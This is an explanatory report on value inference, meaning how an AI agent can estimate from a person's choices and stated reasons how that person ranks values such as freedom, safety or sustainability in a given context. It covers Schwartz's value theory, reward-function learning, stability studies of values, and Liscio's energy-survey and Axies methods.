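# Value inference: how an AI agent can learn what a person values most in a given situation

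## What value inference is and why an AI agent needs it

Value inference is the task of working out, from what a person does and says, which values matter to them in a particular situation and in what order. The term comes from Enrico Liscio, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at Delft University of Technology, and colleagues in the Netherlands and Spain. It is part of value alignment, the wider research effort to build AI systems that act in keeping with human values as well as human instructions. Value inference deals with how a system gets those values in the first place, while much of the other work deals with how to make the system act on them.

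In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as able to browse the web, send email and make purchases with accounts the user connects. Every grocery order such an agent places trades price against health, convenience or animal welfare, even if the user has never thought about how to rank them.

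### Values, rankings and contexts

A value is an abstract motivation that drives a person's opinions and actions. *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024) gives fairness and self-determination as examples; others are freedom, safety and tradition. A person may want a particular car because they value comfort or thrift, but the wish for the car is not itself a value. Valuing is also not quite the same as wanting, since a person can value a colleague's leadership without wanting to lead.

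Most people recognise most of the common values. They differ in how much importance they give to each relative to the others, and the literature calls this relative importance a person's value preferences. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, put the idea formally. They write a person's value system as ⟨V, R⟩. V lists the values under consideration, of which there must be at least one, and R is that person's ranking of them. If V contains sustainability, economic efficiency and self-determination, a possible R is

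sustainability ≻ economic efficiency ~ self-determination,

where ≻ means "ranks above" and ~ marks a tie. The ranking has to be transitive: whoever puts sustainability above economic efficiency, and economic efficiency above tradition, must also put sustainability above tradition. It also has to be total, so that any two values in V either stand in an order or tie.

Totality excludes anyone who says that freedom and loyalty cannot be compared, because "incomparable" is a different answer from "equally important". Liscio and colleagues concede that people may well think this way, but they chose total rankings as a first step, partly because there is no easy way to combine partial rankings from many people fairly. A ranking also records only the order of values, so it doesn't distinguish a person who puts safety slightly above freedom from one who puts it far above.

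Even so, the agent has to distinguish among many possible rankings. With ties allowed, two values can be ranked in 3 ways, three values in 13, five in 541, and ten in more than a hundred million. A single observed choice cannot narrow the possibilities very far.

The decision context is the situation in which a person chooses, including the subject, the options and the people affected. A justification is the person's stated reason for the choice. The formal model reduces each justification to the set of values in V that it mentions, so "it saves us money and it's good for the climate" becomes {economic efficiency, sustainability}. If it mentions none, the set is empty.

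All of this is descriptive. R records what a person puts first, not whether they should. Liscio warns against treating a description of people's values as a guide to what they should value, for instance by letting a system that has learned how people reason about values give value-based medical advice.

### Schwartz's theory and questionnaire

The standard list of values in this field comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, derives values from three things every human group has to cope with: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of the group. The original theory arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. One action can serve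 two neighbouring values, but pursuing a value gets in the way of those on the opposite side. There are two axes of conflict. The first sets openness to change against conservation, which roughly matches the conflict between freedom and safety, and the second sets concern for others against self-interest. Schwartz (2022) describes clashes between particular values, such as tradition and hedonism, as near-universal. Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they need, and a later version has 19 values.

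Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the ten values in an individual. Respondents read 40 short portraits of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" (for hedonism), and mark how much that person is like them, rather than rating abstract words. Most finish within eight minutes. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version. According to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, the score for a value in this version is the mean of its two or three items, and for some analyses it is better to centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's own average. For example, suppose two people both score 5.5 out of 6 on security, but one averages 4.5 over all the items and the other 5.8. Security is then one point above the first person's average and 0.3 below the second's. The questionnaire is fairly imprecise at distinguishing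 individual values, since the 40-item version cleanly separated all ten in only 44% of the 97 samples that Schwartz examined.

Schwartz deliberately leaves context out of all his instruments because he thinks of basic values as holding across situations. The portraits therefore describe what matters to a person in general.

### The argument for inferring values

Liscio argues that an agent needs value inference because two simpler methods are inadequate. In the first, the agent gives its user a questionnaire once and acts on the scores from then on. In the second, a developer builds in one sensible ranking of values for everybody. Some parts of Liscio's argument are better supported than others.

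The case for value inference starts from the norm that AI agents ought to act in line with the value preferences of the people around them. Experiments can't settle whether this norm is right, and someone might reject it, or accept it only within limits, because they think some people rank values badly. But most researchers in the field assume some version of it.

The next step in the argument is that people rank values differently. Liscio's example is the dispute over mask mandates during a pandemic, in which nearly everyone cares about both freedom and safety but the two sides disagree about which comes first. This empirical claim is the safest in the argument, because decades of questionnaire research have found large differences between individuals, even though the average rankings of most societies are fairly similar.

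If people differ in what they value most, any single ranking that developers build in will suit some users and not others. Liscio adds that it would probably reflect the values of a small and powerful group. That is a plausible guess about who builds AI systems and whose opinions they consult, but disagreement among users is reason enough to reject a single ranking.

Liscio's argument against the questionnaire also depends on the claim that one person's ranking of values can change with the context, since disagreement between people is not enough to show that the questionnaire fails. Someone who generally puts freedom before safety may put safety first in a pandemic. If so, a profile that is correct in general will mislead an agent in the situations where the person's ranking changes.

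The pandemic example does not establish this claim, because people can change their stance on a policy when its effects change, even if they still rank their values the same way. For example, a person might always give freedom a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.4. In an ordinary winter, a mask mandate takes away one unit of this person's freedom and adds half a unit of safety. The net effect is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.4, so the person opposes it. In a pandemic, the same mandate adds three units of safety. The net effect becomes 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the person supports it with the same weights. Distinguishing a change in ranking from a change in effects requires evidence about people's reasons or about many of their choices.

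The two sides are fairly close here. Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can reword the questionnaire's instructions to ask about, say, values at work. How large this variation is remains an open question. If it is small, a questionnaire captures most of what an agent needs to know, and value inference refines the result. Liscio and colleagues hold that value preferences tend to be stable over time, which is why they think policy-makers should want to know them. Preferences can be stable in this sense and still depend on the situation. For example, a person might put safety first whenever there is a pandemic and freedom first the rest of the time.

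An agent also needs a way to learn how a person ranks their values. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) argue against asking people outright, because the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical and do not match what people do in real life. Inferring values from actions is also difficult, because the values behind an action are usually implicit. The main rival approach learns a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from observed behaviour. Liscio and colleagues object that this approach assumes people are aware of their own reward functions, and they cite the criticism that it is not feasible to estimate a person's rationality and value preferences at the same time. They propose that the agent interact with the person to gather both their actions and their justifications for them, and use the two together.

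The trust in justifications draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". People who value privacy, for example, are disposed to treat effects on privacy as reasons when they deliberate about what to do. If they chose by deliberating, privacy should come up when they explain the choice. But the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral choices come from intuition and not from reasoning, in which case a justification may be a story that people put together afterwards. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge Haidt's view but set it aside, saying that they want to support public deliberation and not to model how individuals make moral decisions. That restriction is reasonable for a citizens' survey but less suitable for an agent that shops for someone who buys on impulse.

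Two of these claims are testable and still in some doubt: that a person's value ranking shifts with context, and that their justifications reveal the ranking better than their choices do. This report later describes the relevant experiments, along with the methods they were meant to test.

### One choice, several possible rankings

Liscio and colleagues use solar panels to show why choices alone are not enough to infer what a person values. A household, treated as one person for simplicity, may support a solar panel subsidy for the sake of sustainability, economic efficiency, both, or neither, and its support looks the same in every case.

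The household now gets a personal agent and asks it to pick an electricity contract. The green contract costs more than the ordinary one, so the two values conflict for the first time.

| Reason for supporting the subsidy | What the reason suggests about the ranking | Contract that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Sustainability ≻ economic efficiency | The green one |
| Economic efficiency | Economic efficiency ≻ sustainability | The cheap one |
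| Both | Both matter, order unknown | Unclear until the agent asks |
| Neither, for example a wish to depend less on the grid | Nothing about these two values | Unclear, and a third value is missing from the list |

An agent that knew only about the subsidy would have no basis for choosing between the contracts, for two reasons. First, several rankings of values explain the same choice equally well. Second, to infer a value from a choice, the agent needs some prior notion of which values a subsidy serves. That notion typically comes from experts or from what other people said when they chose the same option.

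In Liscio and colleagues' version, such outside information links a subsidy, policy A, to sustainability. A citizen supports policy A but justifies the choice entirely by economic efficiency. From the choice alone, the agent would rank sustainability high among this citizen's values, but the justification suggests that economic efficiency matters more to them. Either the agent has made a mistake, perhaps by misreading the text, or the citizen is inconsistent, and the agent cannot tell which from the data so far.

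The justification does not settle what a household values most either. A household that talks only about the climate may care just as much about money and think that too obvious to mention, or it may prefer to sound public-spirited. The entries in the table's middle column are therefore uncertain. But a justification does at least distinguish between households that make the same choice, which the choice alone cannot do.

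### From behaviour to a ranking

Liscio's thesis divides value inference into three steps. The process uses behavioural data, meaning choices together with their justifications, and each step provides input for the next.

The first step, value identification, uses what many people have said about a subject to produce V, the list of values relevant to that context. Liscio considers general lists, such as Schwartz's ten values, too coarse for practical decisions. In a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, for example, four annotators identified 18 values in residents' justifications, including cost-effectiveness, leadership, and nature and landscape. It is hard to match a resident's objection to wind turbines on the horizon to any of Schwartz's values without losing most of what the resident meant.

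Value classification then takes one justification at a time, along with the list V, and labels it with the values it expresses. For the household that wrote "it cuts our bills", the label would be economic efficiency. Language models are used for this step because reading thousands of justifications by hand is slow.

The third step, value preferences estimation, takes one person's choices and the labels on that person's justifications and returns the ranking R. The agent combines R with V from the first step to get ⟨V, R⟩, that person's value system for this context.

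Because the steps depend on each other, an error in one can cause errors in the others. If the list V has no entry for independence from the grid, the classifier cannot attach that label, and the third step gives the household that cares only about independence a ranking of values that played no part in its decision. Liscio makes a related point with an imaginary citizen, Amber, whose agent asks whether it has understood her correctly. If Amber says no, the fault may be in the list, in the reading of her words or in the ranking itself, and the agent must return to a different step in each case.

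Liscio does not expect a chain of algorithms to produce good estimates unaided, because people find it hard to reason about their values and are often unaware of them until a concrete case comes up. The data they leave behind will therefore be patchy. Liscio wants the agent to help by asking about particular choices. Most people can say why they backed a subsidy, but they might have to guess whether they rank sustainability above economic efficiency. In the thesis, Liscio calls this arrangement hybrid intelligence, in which people and AI systems make up for each other's weaknesses.

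The three steps have two published versions. The 2023 paper by Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues lists identification, estimation and aggregation, which merges many people's value systems into one for a whole society. In that paper, classification is only a language-processing aid to estimation. In the 2024 thesis, Liscio made classification a separate step and moved aggregation to a closing chapter titled "Beyond Value Inference", so the process now ends with one person's value system.

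## Choosing what to infer: a reward function, a stable profile or a ranking for one context

A ranking of one person's values in one context is hard to infer, and a designer may decide that an agent can do its job with something simpler. One alternative is a reward function, which scores outcomes and need not refer to values. Another is a value profile, which scores how important each value is to the person in general. The designer has to choose early because each option needs different data. A reward function needs a record of choices, a profile needs a questionnaire, and a ranking for one context needs choices and justifications from that context.

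### One reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, is a method for finding a reward function under which a person's recorded actions were good choices. If a driver takes the coast road every evening although the motorway is faster, the function has to assign some reward to the coast road for its scenery, quiet or safety. The method assumes that the function stayed the same throughout the record, since otherwise Monday's drive would be no evidence about Friday's.

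Liscio overstates what the method needs in objecting that people would have to be aware of their reward functions. The method only requires their choices to follow those functions closely enough, with some allowance for mistakes. A driver can reliably avoid the motorway without ever having wondered why. A more serious problem is the difficulty of separating a person's rationality from their reward function.

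The objection about awareness applies much better to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot play a game with a shared reward. The person knows the reward function from the start and the robot does not, so the person has a reason to teach the robot through their actions. Someone who has never worked out how much extra driving time the scenery is worth to them cannot take the person's role. The reward function again stays fixed throughout the game.

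Training on pooled human feedback, a common way to make chatbots helpful, asks less of each person. Raters compare two answers, A and B, and a program fits a reward function r so that the chance of a rater preferring A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Raters only have to know which answer they prefer, but all their comparisons are used to fit the same reward function r. Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters prefer blunt advice and 40 prefer gentle advice. The best fit puts the blunt answer's reward ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 above the gentle one's, and training then pushes the chatbot towards blunt answers for everybody. The fit would be identical if a single rater had answered 100 times and chosen the gentle answer 40 times, so it does not distinguish disagreement between raters from one rater's indecision. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*,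 object that such training gives all users one policy even where no answer is right for everyone.

In their standard forms, all three methods are fixed-preference value learning. They learn one function and assume that it holds across situations. Pooled feedback also assumes that it holds across people. But the function measures how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking does not. Nobody has to list the values first, and much of the data comes from things people do anyway. These are strong advantages for a narrow task that the agent repeats every day, such as setting the heating.

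### A value profile that holds across situations

Schwartz's theory gives a reason to infer a stable profile. Norms and attitudes concern particular actions or situations, but a value such as security matters at work, at home and among strangers. An agent that has inferred how much security matters to someone can therefore use that estimate in situations where it has never observed that person.

Two 2026 papers on personalising language models rely on this property. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use value profiles because people who ask a chatbot for advice constantly bring it new situations. A user may ask on Monday about leaving a job and on Thursday about an ageing parent, and feedback on the first answer is little help with the second. The profiles come from the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which 959 people in the United States had filled in. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues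 infer a hidden profile from a few survey answers. They similarly argue that a record of someone's value priorities need not be rebuilt for each task.

Both papers take from Schwartz the idea that a person's priorities hold across situations, and neither tests it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how well a chatbot's answers expressed the priorities in a profile, and they say they were not trying to predict what users would choose. Their system also uses some context, since it selects the values relevant to each question. Answers matched the profile better when the prompt contained only those values than when it contained the whole profile (rank correlation 0.372 versus 0.292).

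That result is compatible with a completely fixed ranking. Tradition may be irrelevant to a question about broadband contracts and matter a lot for one about a wedding, yet keep the same place in the person's ranking. Context can change which values are relevant without changing their order, and only a change in order would make the profile wrong.

### A ranking for each context, and what explicit values add

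Liscio holds that the order of a person's values changes with the situation, the location and the people they are talking to. If so, the agent should estimate a separate ranking for each decision context.

A reward function can also account for context if the designer includes it among the inputs. For example, a function that takes in both the route and the purpose of the trip can favour the motorway for business and the coast road for a holiday. The function stays fixed while the preferences it describes vary with the context. A flexible enough function can reproduce any pattern of choices that a set of context-specific rankings would predict.

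Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, describe a model that is both things at once, a reward function made out of explicit values. It has two parts. The first is a grounding function, G, which scores each option on each value. In their route-planning example, the score for ecology might be the expected CO2 emissions, which a program can estimate from a route's length and average speed. Everyone in a society shares the same G. The second part belongs to one person and turns features of the context c into a set of weights, W(c), one for each value. The overall score of an option e is the weighted sum

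A(c, e) = W(c) · G(e).

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1, so the model cannot represent someone who opposes a value or is indifferent to all of them.

In a made-up example, a driver gives efficiency a weight of 0.8 and ecology 0.2 on a business trip, but gives efficiency 0.3 and ecology 0.7 on a leisure trip.

| Route | Efficiency | Ecology | Score, business trip | Score, leisure trip |
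|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Country road | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The routes have the same value scores on both trips. Only the weights differ, and the driver's preferred route changes with them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose learning the two parts from two sets of comparisons. Domain experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time, saying, for instance, which is more ecological. The driver compares pairs of routes overall, in a known context. The program first fits G to the experts' comparisons, then fits the driver's weights using that G. If the program fitted everything at once, a driver's repeated choice of a polluting route could lead it either to give ecology a low weight or to score the route as ecological. The experts' comparisons rule out the second result.

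A designer with the same data could train a flexible function directly on the features of routes and trips. It might predict better, because it wouldn't depend on efficiency and ecology being the right values. But a driver would learn little from its coefficients on road length. A ranking of values gives the driver an explanation they can understand, such as "on leisure trips you put ecology above speed", and can correct if it is wrong. One correction changes the scores of all routes at once, whereas the flexible function might need many new comparisons.

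Explicit values also help with new kinds of option. If a night train starts running, a function trained on the features of roads has no basis for evaluating it. With explicit values, someone scores the train for efficiency and ecology, and the agent applies the driver's existing weights to those scores. This works only if the weights hold for trains as well as cars, so the benefit shrinks the more a person's priorities depend on context.

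For a related reason, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to limit the number of contexts. If the time of day is one of the features, their model could assign one set of weights at 9:00 and another at 9:01, which no person would have. They suggest grouping similar contexts into clusters, or learning readable rules that say when the weights change. Limiting the contexts also leaves fewer weights to estimate. With ten values whose weights sum to 1, each context has nine weights to estimate, so twenty contexts have 180. Few people will make enough choices in front of an agent for it to estimate that many.

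Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published the design before testing it on data. One weakness is that their G depends on the option but not on the context. The person in the earlier example supports a mask mandate only in a pandemic but weighs freedom and safety the same way throughout. If the mandate has the same features during the pandemic and outside it, G gives it the same scores both times, say −1 for freedom and 0.5 for safety. The model can then fit the person's support during the pandemic only by raising the weight on safety above two thirds, so it would wrongly infer that the person's priorities had changed. A designer can avoid this by including the mandate's effects in each period among its features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list groundings that vary with the context as future work.

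### How stable questionnaire scores are

The case for inferring a profile depends on whether a person's general priorities last, which several panel studies have measured. They mostly report rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is close to 1 if people who score high on security relative to others still do so years later.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* follows adults from 2008 to 2020. The correlation, averaged over nine values, was about 0.53 between successive waves and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Waves three years apart correlated at 0.53, about the same as waves one year apart (0.53 and 0.55), whereas steady change would have lowered the correlation more over three years. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must therefore come from something that appears within a year and does not accumulate,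 such as careless answers or passing moods. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough estimate of 0.83 for how stable the lasting part of people's scores was after the first year.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses German data starting in 1990, when participants were 21 on average. It found correlations of about 0.5 between waves for Schwartz's four broad groups of values. Stability tended to increase with age. For conservation, the group that includes security and tradition, the correlation rose from 0.46 between the first two waves to 0.72 between the last two. An agent should probably update a profile more often for a 20-year-old user than for a 45-year-old.

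*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, a two-wave study, bears on Liscio's favourite example. Correlations between the two waves were 0.71 to 0.78 for the four broad groups of values, and the largest change in average scores was a rise in conservation of only 0.11 standard deviations. The study therefore shows no sign that the population reordered its general values under the pressure of the pandemic. Liscio could reply that the questionnaire measures only what matters in general.

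The panel studies all show that a value profile stays stable for years, but they measured it the same way each time, without reference to a particular situation. Rank-order stability also compares people with one another. If everyone in a group came to care more about safety, the order of people by how much they value it could stay the same, even as safety overtook freedom in many individual rankings.

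### Evidence that rankings change with the situation

The psychologists Clive Seligman and Albert Katz argued in 1996 that people reorder their values depending on the issue. *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues* (Heath, 2004) recounts their example of someone who opposes capital punishment but supports abortion. This person puts the sanctity of life above the state's freedom to take a life when considering capital punishment, but puts a woman's free choice above the sanctity of life when considering abortion.

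Whether the order has changed here depends on how finely one divides the values. If "freedom" is one value, then life outranks it on one issue and comes below it on the other. If a woman's freedom to choose and a state's freedom to kill are separate values, a single ranking covers both issues:

a woman's free choice ≻ sanctity of life ≻ the state's freedom to take a life.

An agent with a coarse list of values will therefore find more changes of ranking than an agent with a fine one.

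Heath notes that in most studies of this kind, researchers intervene between a first and a second measurement of people's values. Seligman and Katz, for example, had participants write an essay about the issue. The intervention makes the results hard to interpret, because writing in favour of abortion rights brings freedom of choice to mind, and participants may temporarily rank it higher for that reason alone.

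Heath's own studies are more direct. In two surveys, 225 and 284 residents of Victoria, British Columbia, first rated their general values on one of Schwartz's scales. They then read several versions of a local conflict between protecting the environment and economic gain, and rated how important both values were in each. The versions differed in whether the resident's own interests were at stake, what other people approved of, and how soon the environmental damage would come. The second survey also varied how soon the economic gain would come.

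The ratings changed with the situation. The immediacy of the damage had the largest effect, followed by self-interest and then social norms, which made a difference only when residents had to decide in public. But the general ratings still influenced the ratings for each situation, and the more strongly a resident endorsed a value in general, the less the situation mattered. Residents who cared strongly about neither value changed their ratings most readily, while those who clearly ranked one above the other changed theirs less. The results were inconclusive for residents who cared strongly about both, although Heath had expected them to pay particular attention to the details of the situation.

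The largest of these effects is open to the same doubt as the pandemic example. Imminent damage raises the stakes for the environment, so a resident who rates environmental protection as "more important in this situation" may be reporting those higher stakes rather than a change in priorities. The effect of social norms is stronger evidence that priorities change, because other people's approval doesn't change the damage or the gain. But making a decision public also introduces another value, the wish to fit in, and gives people a reason to misreport what they care about.

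In a study of daily life, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, including Schwartz, distinguish value traits, meaning what is important to a person in general, from value states, meaning what is important to them during a particular act (*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, 2019). Someone with a strong benevolence trait is quicker to respond when a situation calls for benevolence, but does not behave benevolently all day. With this distinction, Schwartz can say without contradiction that values hold across situations and that situations activate them.

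To measure value states, the group sent 374 Polish participants, most of them young women, seven prompts a day for a week. At each prompt, participants wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and said whether they had chosen to do it. They also rated how important nine goals had been to them during the activity, such as avoiding danger, enjoying themselves or helping people they cared about. In total, participants reported 13,873 acts. In their first paper on these data, *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* (2018), Skimina and colleagues report that value states differed substantially from value traits in their order of importance. They suggest that value states depend more on the situation than on a person's general hierarchy.

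This is the strongest evidence against relying on a profile alone, but it doesn't show that people reorder their values. *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the result as a difference between the typical hierarchies, so it concerns the sample as a whole more than any one person. A low rating can also mean that a value was irrelevant to the act rather than that another value outweighed it. Someone eating lunch will say that helping strangers was unimportant to what they were doing, however much they care about strangers.

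A value profile gives some information about how a person lives over a year, but much less about what they will do on a particular afternoon. Skimina and colleagues asked 703 people how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, and correlated the answers with their value traits. Most of the correlations were weak. Tradition correlated at 0.33 with going to church, and independence of thought at 0.32 with buying books, but these were among the highest. When they combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the correlations averaged 0.32. That average is inflated, because they picked the ten acts for having the highest correlations in the same data.

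None of these studies isolates a change in how a person ranks their values. That would require pairs of situations where the same two values conflict and the person expects the same effects on both values, so that only the setting differs. If the person's choices still reversed, a single set of weights could not explain them.

### Preferences constructed at the moment of decision

A more radical possibility is that "value preferences are constructed at the time of the decision-making." This is the first in the list of short propositions that Liscio submitted to defend, as doctoral candidates in the Netherlands do. The list includes no argument for it, but the idea has a long history in the psychology of choice.

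The classic evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in 1971 offered people pairs of bets. One bet might offer a near-certain $4 and the other about a one-in-three chance of $16. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one when asked to price both. People pay more attention to the probability when choosing and to the prize when pricing. If they had a fixed preference between the bets, both methods should have given the same answer. Slovic later concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the form of the question affects the result.

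According to the strong form of the construction view, a person has no ranking of freedom and safety until something forces them to produce one. Value inference would then have no existing ranking to discover. An agent that asked about choices and an agent that asked for justifications could arrive at different rankings for the same person without either being wrong. "Accuracy" would mean only agreement with the ranking that one way of asking produces. An agent would also share responsibility for the answer, because its question would have helped create the preference it then acted on.

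The panel data count against this strong form. If people made up their priorities from nothing each time, the correlation between their 2008 and 2020 scores would be near zero instead of 0.44. Heath's results count against it too, since general ratings limited how far the situation could move people. A weaker form is more plausible, in which people put together a ranking on the spot from lasting commitments, the facts of the case and whatever the question brings to mind. It would also explain how Liscio can defend the proposition and still hold, with colleagues, that value preferences tend to be stable over time. On the weaker view there is something to infer, but more for someone with firm commitments than for someone with none. Heath's residents who cared little about either value, for example, may have had hardly any ranking to infer.

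A designer can check whether a person has a ranking by having the agent pose the same conflict in two ways, such as a choice between two products and a question about the most the person would pay for the better one. If the answers agree, a ranking probably exists.

### A rule for choosing

A designer should learn a reward function for the individual user, including the obvious features of the context, when the agent handles one kind of decision that comes up often and does little harm if it goes wrong. Setting the heating and planning a daily commute are examples, and neither requires a theory of values. Pooling data from many users is reasonable only where they largely agree.

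A stable profile is the better starting point for an agent that faces many kinds of decision and sees few examples of each. It is easy to obtain and lasts for years, and neither a reward function nor a ranking for one context can guide the agent in a situation it has not met before. The agent should apply only the values relevant to the decision.

A separate ranking for a context is worth the trouble when two of the person's values conflict there, when the person repeatedly departs from the profile, and when different effects don't explain the departure. Take a household whose agent orders the groceries. The profile gives animal welfare a weight of 0.4 and price 0.6, but when there are guests the household buys free-range meat at the same price difference it refuses on other days. Five such dinners suggest a weight of 0.7. A cautious agent would not adopt that figure at once but would average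 it with the profile:

weight = (k × profile weight + n × weight suggested by the context) / (k + n),

where n is the number of decisions seen in the context and k says how many decisions the profile is worth. With k = 10, five dinners give (4 + 3.5) / 15 = 0.5, a tie between the two values. A sixth dinner like the others tips the ranking for evenings with guests, and after forty the weight is 0.64. The profile remains in force for the rest of the week.

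If the household's answers change with the wording of the question, the agent should not settle on a ranking. It can show the household how each option would affect the animals and the budget, and let them choose.

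## Collecting choices with reasons and identifying the values at stake

An agent that orders a household's groceries needs a record of the household's decisions and a list of values to look for in that record before it can estimate how the household ranks its values. The kind of record affects the list, because only some kinds can reveal a value that nobody expected.

### What to record

A value questionnaire is the easiest way to record what people value. But its designers must list the values in advance, and respondents can rate only those. If no item mentions food waste, a household that cares about it cannot tell the agent so through the questionnaire.

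Observed choices have a different weakness. A year of supermarket receipts records hundreds of decisions made with real money, but each purchase, like support for the solar panel subsidy, can reflect several values. Receipts also omit the options the household considered and rejected, so it is hard to tell what it gave up.

Written justifications fill part of this gap, since people name values in their own words and may name some that no designer thought of. Liscio cites a 2015 study in which Boyd and colleagues found that values drawn from free text, such as Facebook status messages, predicted real-world behaviour better than questionnaire scores. However, many people write no justification, and those who do may leave things out.

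Giving reasons also takes the user's time, and people disagree about which acts involve values. Liscio's doubtful cases are brushing one's teeth and explaining a train delay. An agent should therefore ask for reasons only when the options differ in a way that could matter to the user. It should then record the options, their known effects, the choice, the circumstances and the reason in the user's own words. It should also note when the user declined to give a reason, so that nobody later mistakes silence for indifference.

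### The energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân

Participatory Value Evaluation is a type of survey that collects people's choices and their reasons together. The organisers offer citizens a fixed set of policy options and describe the effects of each. They also set a limit, such as a number of points to distribute, so that supporting one option leaves less for the others. Participants can then explain their choices in writing.

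Residents of Súdwest-Fryslân took part in such a survey between 10 April and 3 May 2020. The municipality wanted their help in shaping its energy policy, and hoped to avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable energy projects had met. Liscio and colleagues report that the organisers consulted 45 citizens to develop six options. Each of the 1,376 participants then had 100 points to divide among the options.

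| Policy option | Average points | Most frequent value in the justifications |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | Leadership (349 mentions) |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | Self-determination (305) |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness (102) |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Nature and landscape (269) |
| Betting on energy storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness (89) |
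| Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness (58) |

The last column covers only the five values that Liscio and colleagues kept for their analysis. The average points add up to about 93, which suggests that some participants did not assign all their points. Participants could justify each option they had given points to, and 876 of them (64%) did so at least once. They wrote 3,229 justifications, or between three and four each. For the other 500 participants, the points are the only evidence of what they value.

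The design of the survey affects which values appear in the answers. Of the 458 mentions of leadership, 349 come from the option in which the municipality takes the lead, and of the 391 mentions of self-determination, 305 come from the option in which residents do it themselves. Residents were probably echoing the options' wording to some extent. Cost-effectiveness, which no option mentions, is spread much more evenly across the six options, so it is better evidence of the values residents brought to the survey themselves.

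The survey also invited reasons only for options that a participant supported. Someone who gave large-scale generation no points because it would spoil the view had no obvious place to write that down, though a box for objections would have been easy to add. Participants still mentioned the landscape under that option, perhaps because some people want turbines in a few places to spare the rest.

A parallel survey ran from 29 April to 6 May 2020, during a partial lockdown in the Netherlands. It asked citizens across the country which COVID-19 measures the government should relax first. About 30,000 people took part and gave 59,461 usable justifications. One participant wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again because loneliness and isolation were "a bigger killer than Corona".

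### How Axies turns justifications into a list

*What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) presents Axies, a method in which a small group of annotators, with help from software, draws up a list of values from justifications like these. Axies is designed to find context-specific values, which are values that apply to a particular context and are defined for it. For example, physical health has little bearing on what people share on social media, but privacy matters there and means control over who collects and spreads one's information. To keep the task concrete, the annotators read one justification at a time and ask which values lie behind it.

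In the first phase, exploration, each annotator works alone. Nobody can read 59,461 justifications, so a program chooses which one to show next. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns every justification into a vector of 768 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program also computes a vector for each value v on an annotator's list. It adds up the vectors for the value's name n and its keywords k₁ to kₘ, and scales the sum to length 1:

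M(v) = (M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)) / ‖M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)‖.

The distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way. For each unread justification, the program finds the nearest item among the justifications that anyone in the group has seen and the values that the current annotator has written down. It then shows the justification whose nearest item is farthest away, a technique known as farthest-first traversal.

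Suppose an annotator has already written down "mental health" and "economic prosperity", and three justifications remain. The distances here are made up.

| Unread justification | Distance to nearest one seen | Distance to nearest value | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My mother sits alone all day" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "The shops in our street will go bust" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Nobody keeps to the rules anyway" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

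The program shows the third, because the annotator's list already covers the first well and the second fairly well.

After reading a justification, the annotator can add a value with a name and keywords, change an existing value, or move on. The justification need not name the value. When the annotator adds a value, the program suggests the five words closest to its name as keywords. A chart shows how long ago the list last changed, and annotators stop once several new justifications in a row have added nothing. If a value still seems vague, they can call up justifications close to it.

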